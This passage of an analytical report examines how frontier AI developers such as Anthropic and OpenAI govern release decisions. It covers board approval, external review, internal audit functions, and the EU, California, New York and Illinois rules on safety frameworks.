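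Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. It argues in the new policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and those who stopped will lose the ability to do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in building a model that could automate AI research and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in cases its commitments do not cover.

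The argument about competitors is serious, and Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, whereas SaferAI found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks without clear justification. But a hold is much easier to argue against when it depends on competitors than when it depends on a test score. The example company's managers would only have to show that a rival was close behind, and with a launch two weeks away, they would probably believe that one was.

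The new policy gives the board a larger role when the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. In that case, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the risk report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also explicitly approve it. Anthropic has therefore loosened the rule but requires higher-level approval to use the looser version. SaferAI's proposal has no such safeguard against late changes to a limit.

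In ordinary cases, the directors still receive a risk report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The two then promptly send it to the board and the trust with the internal feedback. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so a launch could easily fall between two of them. It also promises a separate analysis when it deploys a significantly more capable model, but the policy's steps for approval and for informing directors cover only the regular reports. The board receives quarterly updates on alleged rule-breaking and prompt notice of any confirmed case that involves a material safety risk.

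Anthropic has also expanded external review. Since version 3.2, which its change log dates to April (Anthropic, 2026), the trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income, which is a stricter test of independence than the Frontier Model Forum offers. Unless the trust requests a review, one is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model capable enough to replace Anthropic's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may well arrive after the decision.

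OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, as a supplement to its Preparedness Framework. The document assigns responsibility mostly to legal entities. One American company is responsible for compliance in California, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance in the EU. The Irish subsidiary's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The document does not identify which person or team owns cyber misuse risk.

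OpenAI does commit to assessing its framework at least once a year, recording why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, and withholding a model whose remaining risk is too high until further safeguards reduce it. OpenAI submits material changes to the framework to the Irish board and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Legal and compliance staff check that the company follows the framework, but OpenAI does not mention internal audit, for which SaferAI had already given it a score of zero. Input from outside experts remains optional.

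### What an internal audit function would take

To fill the gap in internal audit, companies would have to decide how to set up the function as well as hire auditors. Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that runs AI governance projects, discuss the main choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

The first requirement is a reporting line to the board, as in SaferAI's proposal. A chief audit executive also proposes an audit plan for the coming months, which the board approves. At the example company, the chief executive could not quietly remove the launch process from the plan.

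The auditors can work at three levels. At the model level, they check whether tests of dangerous capabilities are valid and whether filters are reliable. At the system level, they check the controls around the model, such as access to its weights, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they check who made decisions, whether warnings reached the right people and whether anyone overrode a release gate.

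Gomez and colleagues judge model audits to be the most expensive and disruptive of the three. The results also go out of date fastest, because attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Governance audits cost least, barely delay a launch and stay valid longest, because reporting lines change less often than models do. These are estimates, not measurements, but they are plausible. It therefore seems odd that developers already pay outside specialists to test their models, while there is little evidence that anyone does what should be the easier job of checking whether the company followed its own framework.

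Staffing must balance expertise, secrecy and independence. An in-house team protects confidential information best, but its members depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent, but it needs access to some of the company's most sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists as needed. This would also help with the shortage of people who understand both auditing and frontier models. For example, the executive could have staff review board papers and hire a specialist to judge whether the filter tests were realistic.

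How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor checking whether the directors heard about the warning level needs little more than policies, internal reports and minutes. Checking whether the testers tried hard enough to get past the filters also requires interviews, test results and probably system logs. Each extra person with technical access adds to the risk of a leak, so the paper discusses giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, or limiting how long they can see material and how much they can retrieve.

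Annual audits would be too infrequent for some purposes. The paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a company releasing at that rate would launch three models between audits. Quarterly audits or rapid reviews before important decisions would catch more, but they would interrupt the safety teams more often. An annual audit of governance could still be worthwhile. If it found that managers had skipped the risk team's review at the last launch, the board could require that review before the next one.

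### Which requirements have entered law

European rules come closest to prescribing how companies should organise risk management. In the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask signatories to allocate responsibility for overseeing systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements are adequate. This is close to the three lines model with a board above it. One accepted way to comply is to give the supporting and monitoring task to a separate risk officer, an executive who does not also run research or product development. This role is largely absent from company frameworks.

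The assurance goes to the board or an equivalent body, but signatories can choose who provides it and how, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* points out. The code is also voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can enforce them, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

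California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow it, but they can choose those practices themselves. They must also give employees an anonymous channel for safety concerns and share those concerns with the company's officers and directors at least every quarter. With quarterly reporting, a tester's doubts about the filters should reach the board, but perhaps not until two months after the launch.

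In California, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives voluntary promises some legal force, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep them vague. If the example company published a rule that its filters must stop 80% of attacks, launching with filters that stop only 60% could be a violation. A regulator would have far more trouble proving a violation if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

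New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement will apply regardless of what a developer's own framework promises. A yearly audit will usually examine launches that have already happened, so a company that wants its release process tested before a launch will still need internal auditors or a separate arrangement with outside ones.
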